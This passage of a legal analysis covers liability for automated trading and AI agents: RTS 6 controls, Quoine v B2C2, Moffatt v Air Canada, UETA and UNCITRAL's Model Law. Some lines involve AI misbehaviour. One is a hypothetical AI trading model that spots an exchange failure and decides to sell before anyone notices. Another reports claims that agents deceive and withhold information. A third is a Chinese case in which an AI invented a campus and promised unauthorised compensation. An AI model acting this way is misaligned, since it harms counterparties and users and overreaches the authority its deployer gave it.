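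Every year the firm must assess its algorithms, controls and compliance, and correct any faults it finds. Its risk management function writes a report on the assessment, internal auditors check it and senior managers approve it. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the busiest volume of the previous six months. These reviews can miss the same problems that Knight's did. In November 2020 Citigroup's auditors judged that the automatic pre-trade checks in electronic execution were working effectively, though they found fault with a third of the controls they reviewed. An outside reviewer later found that the bank had tested each system separately and never followed an order from entry to the market. Entering 58 million in the wrong box during such an end-to-end test would have made the missing limit obvious.

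### When clients trade through a firm's access

Some firms give clients direct electronic access, which lets the clients send orders to an exchange under the firm's trading code. When a hedge fund's algorithm trades this way through a bank, RTS 6, like the US rule, requires the bank to pass every order through limits that only the bank can change. The bank must also monitor the fund's trading live and be able to stop it. It must examine the fund's systems before granting access and reassess them every year.

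According to ESMA, both the fund and the bank must comply with RTS 6 if the fund is itself an authorized investment firm. Otherwise, the bank alone is responsible. If the fund has its own limits, a single bug is unlikely to make both those and the bank's limits fail, which is an advantage given what happened to Citigroup's router in 2021.

### What the FCA found in 2025

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and their yearly self-assessments had generally improved since a 2018 review. Many firms used an internal server to stop bad orders before those orders could leave the firm.

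The weaknesses were mostly in the people and procedures around the controls. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for a limit. Some compliance staff understood too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. At some firms, a few people had to investigate many alerts about possible market abuse. Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the seller's simulation tests. Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6.

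The result is encouraging but covers only ten firms, which may not resemble a large bank with many linked systems. The FCA also started from the firms' own assessments, although it then requested data and met with them. The follow-up seems to have been light. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request that September, the FCA said it had asked two firms for attestations, or formal assurances, and had sent no further data requests.

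### Algorithms that use AI

RTS 6 applies to trading algorithms that use AI, although it doesn't mention AI. ESMA describes firms in which an AI model produces a trading signal and a conventional program turns it into orders, often with no person involved. It expects firms to set limits that account for the full range of possible signals, including those from models that may respond differently to the same input.

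In the same non-binding guidance, ESMA asks national regulators to check how firms cover AI in their yearly self-assessments. Firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This may be difficult for a large neural network, though hard blocks work without such an explanation. The EU's AI Act adds little because it doesn't currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk.

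ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. It says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a model. A firm that retrains its model every trading day would go through about 250 versions between yearly assessments, so it would have to automate most of those tests.

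## What the other side must notice: Quoine v B2C2 and Moffatt v Air Canada

The traders who dealt with Knight had almost no duty to notice its mistake, because stock exchanges decide whether to cancel trades based on the price. Under contract law, what the other side knew also matters, and that is hard to judge when a program did the dealing. Judges in Singapore had to decide this question after a trading firm's software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. A Canadian tribunal faced a simpler version after an airline's chatbot gave a bereaved passenger the wrong rule about refunds.

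### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also traded on it as a market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so that customers have someone to trade with. Quoine accounted for about 98 percent of the market-making trades on the exchange. A program called the Quoter fetched prices from other exchanges and placed Quoine's orders.

On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several systems but overlooked a change that the Quoter needed. The Quoter lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (Singapore International Commercial Court, 2019), the trial judge found that Quoine didn't notice because the Quoter's error notifications were off.

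Over the next six days, customers used up most of the remaining orders. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software valued their debts at the cost of buying the ether back from the orders on offer. With hardly any orders left, it calculated late on April 19 that both might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

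The software began buying ether for Pulsar at 11:31 p.m. GMT at about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the going rate. When offers at that price ran out, it bought from other traders at up to 1 bitcoin. At 11:52 p.m. an English trading firm, B2C2, offered ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin, and the software bought that too.

B2C2's own program had set those prices. It normally calculated them from other orders on the exchange, but Maxime Boonen, the co-founder who wrote most of it, had foreseen that there might be no other orders. To keep the program running, he gave it a "deep price" to use instead. This was originally close to infinity and later about 50 bitcoin per ether. In June 2016 he lowered it to 10, partly so that the exchange wouldn't reject the orders. He wanted a price that B2C2 "would not regret" if somebody accepted it. The program also limited how much ether B2C2 could sell in each order,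 but not how much bitcoin it could receive. The firm's two founders watched its trades from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., so nobody was watching at midnight.

B2C2 sold 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades, or seven by the trial judge's count. At the dollar rates B2C2 used internally, the ether was worth about $15,500 and the bitcoin $3.7 million. Pulsar's account held only 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange's software took more than 3,000 from it without checking the balance.

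At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine cancelled the trades that day, and B2C2 sued.

### Why the trades stood

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". In March 2017 Quoine had posted a risk statement on its website that mentioned cancelling trades at an "aberrant value". But it hadn't told customers that this changed their contract, so the judges held that the statement didn't change it. Quoine then had to argue that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake.

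A contract usually binds someone who made a mistake, because the other side can't be expected to know about it. The doctrine of unilateral mistake is an exception, and in Singapore it has two branches. At common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. Deliberately ignoring an obvious mistake counts as actual knowledge. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, judges may set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

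In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges held that neither branch helped Quoine. They began by finding that the contracts were between B2C2 and the two customers, and were formed when one program's offer met the other's order. Two programs can make a contract that neither party knows of, much as a ticket machine can sell a ticket while its owner is asleep.

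The majority then asked whether the buyers had been mistaken about a term. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. That belief alone didn't free him from the contract, even if the farmer knew of it. He could get out of the contract only if the farmer knew he thought it promised old oats. *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus*, an English case from 2008, took the same approach to the settlement of a shipping claim. One company had used the wrong unloading date in its calculations, and an employee on the other side noticed and kept quiet. The settlement was still binding because the date was not one of its terms.

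The price of 10 bitcoin was a term, but both programs had worked as designed, one by offering ether at 10 bitcoin and the other by buying at the best available price. The majority thought the buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail, which was a mistake about the circumstances. The trial judge had thought the mistake was about the price. If the majority is right, people who buy through a program that follows its code can hardly ever be mistaken about a term, so the common-law branch offers them little. Even Lord Mance, who dissented, agreed with the majority on this point.

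The majority left open whether equity covers a wider class of mistakes, then considered what B2C2 knew. No one there knew of the trades as they happened, but the program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. Because its behavior came from choices Boonen had made in advance, the judges looked at his state of mind from the time he wrote the code until the contracts were made. His e-mail came too late to count, and in any case they thought it showed surprise.

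The question then was whether Boonen had set the price knowing, or with reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he had meant to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in a volatile market. Boonen thought a sale at 10 bitcoin unlikely and hadn't considered in detail how one might happen. The trial judge called his programming "opportunistic" but not "sinister", and the majority saw no reason to disagree.

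Quoine had also asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting on an exchange floor just before the deal, where anyone would have spotted the error. The majority refused because the parties had chosen to trade without a chance to review each contract, and the judges would not add one afterwards. This part of the decision probably matters most to anyone who deploys an automated agent, because a firm that gives up reviewing each action can't later escape a contract by proving that a reviewer would have rejected it.

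### What a reasonable trader would have seen

Lord Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. If the only possible explanation was a fundamental error, the mistaken side should be able to have the contract set aside. Boonen's e-mail made this an easy case because it showed that B2C2 had recognized the breakdown as soon as a person looked.

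Lord Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", thought the majority's question was nearly impossible to answer in Quoine's favor. Boonen would have had to foresee this particular breakdown, or to believe that every conceivable sale at 10 bitcoin must be a mistake. The question also excluded the state of the market at the time, which usually matters most. If a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, a buyer who knows the market can tell that something is wrong. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and could have seen at once that ether had not really risen 250-fold.

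Someone else may already have relied on the trade, so Lord Mance placed his rule in equity, where judges can refuse to undo a contract if that would harm an innocent third party. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine exchanges before Quoine acted, but nobody argued that this prevented a reversal. Lord Mance also didn't think Quoine's carelessness should decide the matter, since the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten a cable.

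His test is easy to apply when the price is 250 times the market rate, but much harder when it is closer to that rate. Some of the ether the software bought from other traders cost 0.05 bitcoin, about 25 percent above the market rate, and a reasonable trader might have attributed that to light evening trading. An exchange can avoid such disputes by setting fixed cancellation thresholds, as US stock exchanges do, as long as it puts them in its contract and tells its customers.

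The majority's approach does give exchanges a strong reason to take care. Quoine could probably have prevented the loss more cheaply than anyone else, with a working error notification or a balance check. A balance check would have limited the bitcoin taken from Pulsar to 13.5. Lord Mance's rule would weaken this incentive by making such failures less expensive for exchanges.

But the majority's approach also rewards traders for placing extreme offers that someone else's faulty software may accept. B2C2's gain was the other side's loss, so reversing the trades would have destroyed no value. When people discover an error within hours and no third party has relied on it, Lord Mance's rule seems better.

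### Traders who know and programs that notice

Suppose someone had told Boonen at 11:40 p.m. that Quoine's price feed had failed, and he had left the program running in the hope of selling at 10 bitcoin. He might still win, although the majority wrote that it would be wrong to ignore knowledge gained after programming. The buyers' mistake would still concern the exchange rather than a term of the contract, and in *Statoil* even knowing of such a mistake and staying silent made no difference. Quoine would have to rely on equity, where the majority left the question open. Under Lord Mance's test, the trades could be set aside whether or not anyone had told Boonen.

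The majority's approach also gives a trader some reason not to monitor its trades. B2C2 was legally safer with an empty office than with night staff who might have seen the price and understood it. Courts treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but they surely wouldn't treat going home for the night the same way. This incentive is hard to reconcile with the European rules on live monitoring.

A different programmer might choose a price of 10 bitcoin because exchanges sometimes break down. The majority described in two ways what he would have to know for it to count against him. In one passage, it is enough that he foresaw a possible mistake, or should have, and designed the program to exploit it. In another, he must have known or had reason to know that *only* a mistaken party would ever accept the offer. If he expects 95 of every 100 such sales to come from faults and five from genuine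 panics, he fits the first description but not a literal reading of the second. Judges would probably prefer the first, because otherwise a programmer could excuse almost any trap by pointing to an unlikely innocent use. Under Lord Mance's test, a court would undo a sale caused by a breakdown and uphold one made in a real panic, whatever the programmer's motive.

An AI model might detect the error itself. Suppose B2C2 had used one, and at 11:52 p.m. it wrote in its log that the price was 250 times the market rate, that the exchange had probably failed, and that it was best to sell before anyone noticed. Suppose also that nobody at B2C2 opened the log until morning.

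*Quoine* remains a leading common-law authority on responsibility for trading algorithms, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), but the majority's reasoning was about deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own. Kolt argues that AI agents are no longer accurately described as machines that simply respond to their programming, since they can already deceive people and strategically withhold information.

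Tracing the model's decision back to a programmer would not work well. The provider's engineers never thought about Quoine, and the deployer may have written little more than an instruction to trade profitably. If judges considered only what these people knew, B2C2 would keep the bitcoin even though its own software had produced text identifying the mistake.

Judges could instead treat the model's finding as the deployer's knowledge, as they often do with what a human agent learns on the job. However, a program is not an agent in law, and a model that suspects a breakdown 20 times a day will usually be wrong. More modestly, judges could ask whether the deployer should have arranged for such a warning to pause the trade or reach a person. Under Lord Mance's test, they would not need to decide whether the finding counts as the deployer's knowledge, because the log would only be evidence that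 the error was obvious. The optional Article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law on automated contracting is closer to his approach, because it depends on what the party relying on an unexpected action could reasonably have known.

### The chatbot on Air Canada's website

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. Its answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. An employee told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply.

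Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care and had carelessly given false or misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that the duty arose from the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer.

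Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it.

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the policy page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. A customer who did compare them would have found a contradiction and had no way to know which answer was right. The time needed for checking also supports his conclusion. If 10,000 customers each spent two minutes on it, that would take more than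 300 hours in total, while one employee could compare the chatbot's answers with the policy in an afternoon.

The standard was reasonable care, so a company is not automatically liable for every false answer. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough. A company might do better if it had records showing that it tested its chatbot regularly and corrected errors promptly, or if it had a suitable contract term. Air Canada tried to rely on its tariff, which sets out its conditions, but never produced the relevant part.

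Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, C$812.02 in all. (Two of the sums behind the damages are each C$10 out, both in the airline's favor, so the figure should apparently have been C$670.88.)

### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal is an online body that decides certain claims of up to C$5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Rivers decided the case from written submissions, without a hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Moffatt could enforce the order through the Provincial Court, but the reasoning doesn't bind other judges. As National Magazine remarked, the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from a small claims court.

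A higher court has since reached a similar result. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a medical practice liable for false statements by the chatbot on its website and rejected the defense that the chatbot was a third party.

A Chinese decision from January 2026 appears to go the other way. Sixth Tone reports that a user named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang showed that the campus did not exist, the system told him it would pay compensation if it was wrong and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI system can't make a legally binding promise of its own, and that the developer had not authorized this one to make promises on its behalf. Neither side appealed, according to the law firm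 Gowling WLG.

The decisions conflict less than they appear to. Moffatt asked the tribunal only to compensate for careless information, not to enforce a promise. Gowling WLG describes the Chinese approach to inaccurate answers as based on fault too. Customers also have better reason to trust an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares than a general-purpose system about another organization's campus. The Hangzhou court's reasoning would be little help to a shop that uses an AI agent to make offers to customers, because the shop has authorized the agent to make them.

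English law may well take the same approach as *Moffatt*. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements of the law, addressed liability for harm caused by AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* explains that a company may be liable for a chatbot's misstatement if it adopted or authorized the output, or held it out to others. The statement is less useful for *Quoine* because, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes, the taskforce left contract formation out of its consultation. The German and Chinese cases don't test *Quoine* either, since both concern what a chatbot told a user rather than a contract between two programs.

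### A windfall and a refund

Neither B2C2 nor Moffatt had to look for the other side's mistake, and both won against the business whose system had gone wrong. But Moffatt had a much stronger claim to protection, because a refund within 90 days is a plausible policy and few passengers could have known it was wrong. A professional trader, by contrast, could see immediately that a price was 250 times the market rate.

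Moffatt nevertheless had to show more than B2C2, which did not have to prove that it reasonably believed anything. Moffatt had to show reasonable reliance, and would probably have failed if the chatbot had offered flights to Toronto for a dollar.

They also had different things at stake. Cancelling the trades would have put B2C2 roughly back where it started, apart from the bitcoin it had resold. Refusing the refund would have left Moffatt out of pocket for a trip that, as Rivers accepted, Moffatt would not have taken on such short notice at full fare. It seems fair to expect more of a professional who stands to gain from an error than of a consumer who stands to lose by one. Similarly, the law firm Enyo Law reports the UK taskforce's view that judges are less likely to find contributory negligence in a non-commercial user of AI than in a commercial one.

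The same problem could easily arise with boxes. Suppose the supplier's website lists boxes at one cent instead of a dollar, and the manufacturer's purchasing program orders 10,000 overnight. If a clerk had placed that order knowing the price was wrong, the contract would be void. In *Digilandmall.com* (2005), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against buyers who knew a price was a mistake. But if a simple program places the order and nobody at the manufacturer has foreseen such errors, the manufacturer could probably keep the bargain under the majority's reasoning in *Quoine*.

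The manufacturer could easily have its program hold any order priced at less than a tenth of the usual amount until a person has looked at it. It has little reason to do so under the majority's rule, because the check can only make it miss a bargain, but it would have some reason under Lord Mance's rule, because it might otherwise have to return boxes it had already started to use.

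## Statutes and model terms for contracts that no person reviewed

Courts developed the law of mistake for people, and the judges in *Quoine* had to apply it to a contract between two programs. Some legislators and law reformers have instead written rules specifically for automated contracts. They agree that a contract can bind a firm even if nobody there reviewed it, but they differ on when the firm can get out of it. None of their rules for business contracts directly requires a firm to monitor its agent, though several make it costly not to.

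### The American statute of 1999

The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model text for states to adopt. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or answers transactions without anyone's review. Massachusetts's version of the Act's section 14, *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

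Under the Act's official comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. One example in the comments is a computer that issues purchase orders when it receives inventory information, which is almost exactly what the box manufacturer's program does. The manufacturer therefore can't escape the order for 10,000 boxes by showing that everyone was asleep. E-SIGN, a federal statute, has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. New York's statute doesn't mention electronic agents, but Proskauer suggests that courts there could turn to E-SIGN.

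Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. Section 10 covers errors, and part of it depends on which side carried out a check.

### Skipping an agreed check

A security procedure is a method that two parties agree on to confirm that a message is genuine or to detect errors in it. If one party follows an agreed procedure for detecting errors and the other skips it, the first can avoid the effect of a mistaken message if the other would have found the error by following the procedure. The Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error* contains this rule in nearly its original wording.

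Suppose the supplier has agreed to phone a named employee of the manufacturer before accepting any order above 1,000 boxes. The manufacturer's program orders 10,000 at night, and the supplier's system accepts the order without a call. A call would have exposed the mistake, so the manufacturer can cancel. According to the official comments, the rule works against whoever was in the best position to avoid the error. That party closely resembles Calabresi's least-cost avoider. Here the two firms decided in advance who should check, so a court does not need to compare their costs.

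The result changes if the agreement requires the employee to confirm large orders in writing, but the manufacturer lets its program do so instead and the program confirms its own mistake. Because the manufacturer skipped the procedure, this rule gives it no right to cancel. The supplier has that right but doesn't want to use it. The manufacturer must rely on the law of mistake, where having skipped the procedure will hardly help its case.

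The type of procedure matters too. Software that compares the order sent with the order received will detect that 100 became 1,000 on the way, but not that the program chose to order 10,000, because both copies show the same number. Section 10 may not cover a program's bad choice at all, since it applies to errors that occur "in a transmission between the parties", but the official comments suggest that it does. They call an electronic agent's own mistake a "system error" and apply the rule on security procedures to it, or the law of mistake if that rule doesn't apply.

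### Whether users can undo their own agent's mistakes

Another part of section 10 protects people who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's program. Suppose a shopper on the supplier's website types 1,000 instead of 100, and the site gives no chance to correct the number. The shopper can undo the order if they notify the supplier promptly on learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return the boxes, and have not used or benefited from them. A confirmation screen removes this right, so sellers have a good reason to add one. The parties can't exclude this rule by contract, though they can vary the rule on security procedures.

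Stern and Greenwood take this rule much further in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*. They imagine a shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. In their view, the customer can reverse the purchase if the assistant offered no way to prevent or correct the error, regardless of the provider's terms. If so, every seller would bear the risk that its customers use badly designed software.

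The wording of the statute doesn't support them. It covers only errors that the individual makes, as the official comments confirm, and this customer made no error in asking for one mug. The individual must also make the error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", but an assistant that shops for a customer is the customer's own agent.

The argument is more plausible if the customer mistypes the instruction and asks for 100 mugs. The provider may run the assistant on its own servers, so perhaps the customer was dealing with the provider's agent. But the statute would then let the customer undo only the instruction, because that is the message the provider received. The order went to the mug seller, whose website may well have shown a confirmation screen that the assistant clicked through. The customer might have a claim against the provider, but the sale would stand.

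Proskauer is more cautious. It considers section 10 possibly relevant to an agent's mistakes, but expects courts to look mainly to the provider's terms of service and fall back on general contract law. In one of its examples, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food, and the agent orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. A person would have understood the request, so the user made no error to undo. The user may not recover much from the provider either, since the terms for early devices of this kind disclaimed responsibility for what the devices did.

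Stern and Greenwood also advise providers to show users each purchase before it becomes final. They point out that a user who could have corrected a purchase and didn't has arguably adopted it. This is sound advice for providers, but users who approve purchases by habit will catch few mistakes and will find it harder to argue afterwards that a purchase was unauthorized.

A party may still escape a contract under the law of mistake. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the standard American summary, requires that the mistake concerned a basic assumption and had a material adverse effect on the party, and that the party does not bear the risk of the mistake. It also requires either that the other side had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Stern and Greenwood apply this test to an assistant that books a trip to Paris, France, for a conference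 in Paris, Texas. A French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the assistant had added a note that the guest was coming for the conference in Texas.

In the boxes case, the supplier's record of monthly orders for 100 would serve the same purpose as that note. The manufacturer's main difficulty is that a court could easily decide that a firm accepts the risk of a program's mistakes when it lets the program buy things without review.

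### The UNCITRAL Model Law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to states that December. A model law has no force until a state enacts it. This one defines an automated system as a computer system that can act without "the necessary review or intervention" of a person. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the guide published with the law that a system can meet this definition even if someone supervises it, because of the word "necessary". The manufacturer's program would remain an automated system even if a clerk glanced at its orders every morning. The definition covers deterministic programs like those in *Quoine* as well as AI models whose output varies. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because they didn't want to suggest that software has a will of its own.

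Article 5, much like section 14 of the American statute, prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. The contract can still be challenged on other grounds. For example, if the two firms have agreed that a manager must sign any order above 1,000 boxes, an order of that size can fail because it is unsigned.

Article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from the action. The order for 10,000 boxes is therefore the manufacturer's, not that of the company whose AI model the program runs on, even though the result was unexpected. If a purchasing company runs the program on the manufacturer's behalf, ordinary agency law still applies. Other law governs liability, so the manufacturer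 keeps any claim it has against its provider.

Article 10 prevents a party from excusing a breach of the law solely on the ground that it used an automated system. UNCITRAL intends this to cover breaches of contract. If the manufacturer's program fails to pay for a delivery, the firm can't defend itself just by blaming the program. The drafters had considered making whoever operates a system responsible for making sure it complies with the law. They dropped this idea when they shifted their attention to the contracting parties, because the operator may be an outside company. The final text doesn't require anyone to monitor a system, but a deployer that doesn't monitor still has to answer for any breach.

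The drafters also discussed a rule for establishing what a party knew or intended when its program acted. One suggestion was to look at the program's design and the circumstances in which the party deployed it. They left the matter to judges, so courts in a state that enacts only the mandatory articles would still have to choose between the majority's approach and Lord Mance's in *Quoine*.

### Two conditions for disowning an order

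States can add article 8, which deals with unexpected actions. A deployer normally bears the risk of what its system does. Under article 8, however, the counterparty can't rely on an action if both of these conditions hold:

1. The deployer could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The counterparty knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the deployer did not expect it.

The article applies to programming errors, transmission errors and outside interference as well as to odd behavior by an AI model. It doesn't apply to a person's typing error, and the parties can agree on a different rule. The order for 10,000 boxes might come out as follows:

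| Circumstances | Could the manufacturer have expected it? | Should the supplier have known it was unexpected? | Can the supplier rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program has worked well for years, and this supplier has always shipped 100 boxes a month | No | Yes | No |
| The program has worked well, but the supplier is new and knows nothing about the firm | No | No | Yes |
| The program ordered 5,000 boxes by mistake last month, and the firm left it running | Probably | Yes | Probably |
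| It is November, and the firm has bought 10,000 boxes before each of the last three Christmases | Perhaps | Probably not | Probably |

Each condition gives one of the firms a reason to check. The first is objective, so the manufacturer gains nothing by not reading its records. If the records would have revealed last month's mistake, a judge may find that the manufacturer could have expected another. The second gives the supplier a reason to compare new orders with old ones, because it might otherwise ship boxes that it can't charge for.

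Whether article 8 helps a firm that uses AI depends largely on how specifically a judge describes the action. If the judge calls it a mistake, the article would almost never help, because anyone who uses an AI model can expect it to make some mistakes. It would almost always help if the judge describes the action as ordering exactly 10,000 boxes on a particular night, which nobody can expect. Under the guide, judges should consider the particular action, the type of transaction and the parties' past practice. This suggests a description somewhere in between, such as an order a hundred times the usual size.

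The second condition is hard to apply when the supplier's software accepts the order at night, because an employee would have noticed the number but none was there. The text doesn't settle whether the supplier should also have known what a sensible software check would have flagged. If it need not have known this, the supplier would be better protected with no one on duty, as B2C2 was under the majority's reasoning.

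In *Quoine*, the unexpected action was the purchase of ether at about 250 times the market rate, which the two buyers could hardly have expected. The second condition would probably be met if judges asked what a reasonable trader would have known on seeing the trades, but it might not be if they considered only what B2C2 knew before and during the trades. Even if both conditions were met, the buyers could still lose, because Article 8 applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and Quoine's terms made filled orders "irreversible".

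### Terms that firms can adopt themselves

Two firms can also write such rules into their contract without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute, an association of scholars and practitioners that drafts model rules, is preparing terms for this purpose with UNCITRAL. The version of May 28, 2026 is a working draft that the Institute's governing bodies have not approved (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*). The project is due to end in March 2027 (European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*).

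The terms are meant for a framework agreement between businesses that deal with each other regularly, or for the rules of an online marketplace. The parties agree not to challenge a contract merely because no person supervised the system. Each must set its system's limits or objectives to match those in the contract, and guarantees that it has done so. This makes the pre-set limit, which would otherwise be optional for the manufacturer, an obligation to the supplier. The contract can also restrict which systems the parties may use. Under one of the draft's options, a party that uses a different system must compensate the other for any losses and may lose the right to disown unexpected results.

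The party that uses a system normally bears the effects of its actions. The draft makes an exception for an "unexpected outcome" and offers three definitions of that term. Suppose the contract allows orders of up to 5,000 boxes and lets the manufacturer set a lower limit in its own program. The manufacturer sets the limit at 1,000, but a fault makes the program ignore it.

| An outcome is unexpected if it ... | Order for 3,000 boxes | Order for 10,000 boxes |
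|---|---|---|
| falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract | Not unexpected | Unexpected |
| is not one that the parties could reasonably expect from such a system, given its purposes | Open to argument | Unexpected |
| departs from the limits or objectives that the user set | Unexpected | Unexpected |

The supplier would prefer the definition based on the contract, because it knows the contract's limit and can program its website to reject larger orders. The definition based on the user's settings protects the manufacturer best, but the supplier can't see those settings, and the manufacturer holds most of the evidence of what they were.

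None of the three definitions depends on whether the supplier could have known that something was wrong. A new supplier that ships 10,000 boxes in good faith can demand payment under article 8, but not under some of the draft terms. The terms therefore favor deployers more than the Model Law they are based on, and suppliers have reason to consider them carefully before signing.

### How a notice term makes the deployer look

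The draft offers four options for what happens after an unexpected outcome:

| Option | Effect on the party that used the system | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| A | The action does not bind it | None required |
| B | It can object if it could not reasonably have expected the action, and the two parties may then decide that the action does not bind it | It must notify the other party promptly |
| C | The action does not bind it, but it may choose to accept the action | It must give prompt notice of either choice |
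| D | The action does not bind it if it gives notice | Without prompt notice, the action binds it |

Option A would let the manufacturer speculate at the supplier's expense. After an accidental order for 10,000 boxes at a dollar each, it could wait to see how the price moved, then keep quiet and take the boxes if it rose to $1.20 or disown the order if it fell to 80 cents. Option B avoids this but makes the manufacturer depend on the supplier's agreement. Option C requires notice but doesn't state what happens if the manufacturer gives none, and Option D does.

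Option D in effect gives the manufacturer a duty to monitor. The manufacturer can't give notice of an order it hasn't seen, so if it doesn't look, it will have to pay for the boxes. As with a supplier that ignores a suspicious order, the only penalty is the loss of a right.

How often the manufacturer has to check depends on the word "promptly", but the draft doesn't define it or say whether the period starts with the order or with its discovery. Under the American rule on individuals' errors, the period starts when the individual learns of the mistake. If option D worked that way, a firm that never checked could not miss the deadline, so the term would create hardly any duty. The two firms would do better to specify a period that starts with the order.

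Suppose the program places such an order once in 200 days and the manufacturer loses $5,000 each time it has to keep the boxes, an average of $25 a day. A clerk who costs $40 an hour needs ten minutes to check recent orders, so each check costs about $6.67. If the contract allows 24 hours for notice, one check a day is enough and worth the money. If it allows one hour, the manufacturer needs 24 checks a day, which cost $160. Having a person check is worth the money only if the notice period is longer than about six and a half hours. With a shorter period, the manufacturer would need software to check the orders.

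The supplier has the opposite concern. Its truck leaves at six in the morning, so a notice that arrives the next evening is prompt enough under the contract but too late to stop the delivery. The firms could agree that the supplier will hold any unusually large order until the period for notice has passed. Most orders would still go out at once, and the clerk would have a day to find the few that shouldn't be sent.

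### Assistants that buy for consumers

Consumers rarely negotiate a framework agreement with a shop. The European Law Institute (ELI) has separate proposals for them, which it adopted on April 15, 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). They concern "digital assistants", meaning AI-driven applications that consumers or businesses use in consumer transactions. *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* lists four subjects: the design of assistants, the terms on which businesses supply them, the contracts that people make through them and suppliers' liability to third parties. A business's obligations depend on its size.

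Rules on design matter to consumers because a consumer can cap an assistant's spending or stop a purchase only if the assistant has a control for it. The manufacturer could pay a programmer to add a limit of 1,000 boxes, but someone who uses an assistant to buy groceries has to accept the settings that come with it. These rules, too, are only proposals to legislators.

### Ordinary contract law or special rules

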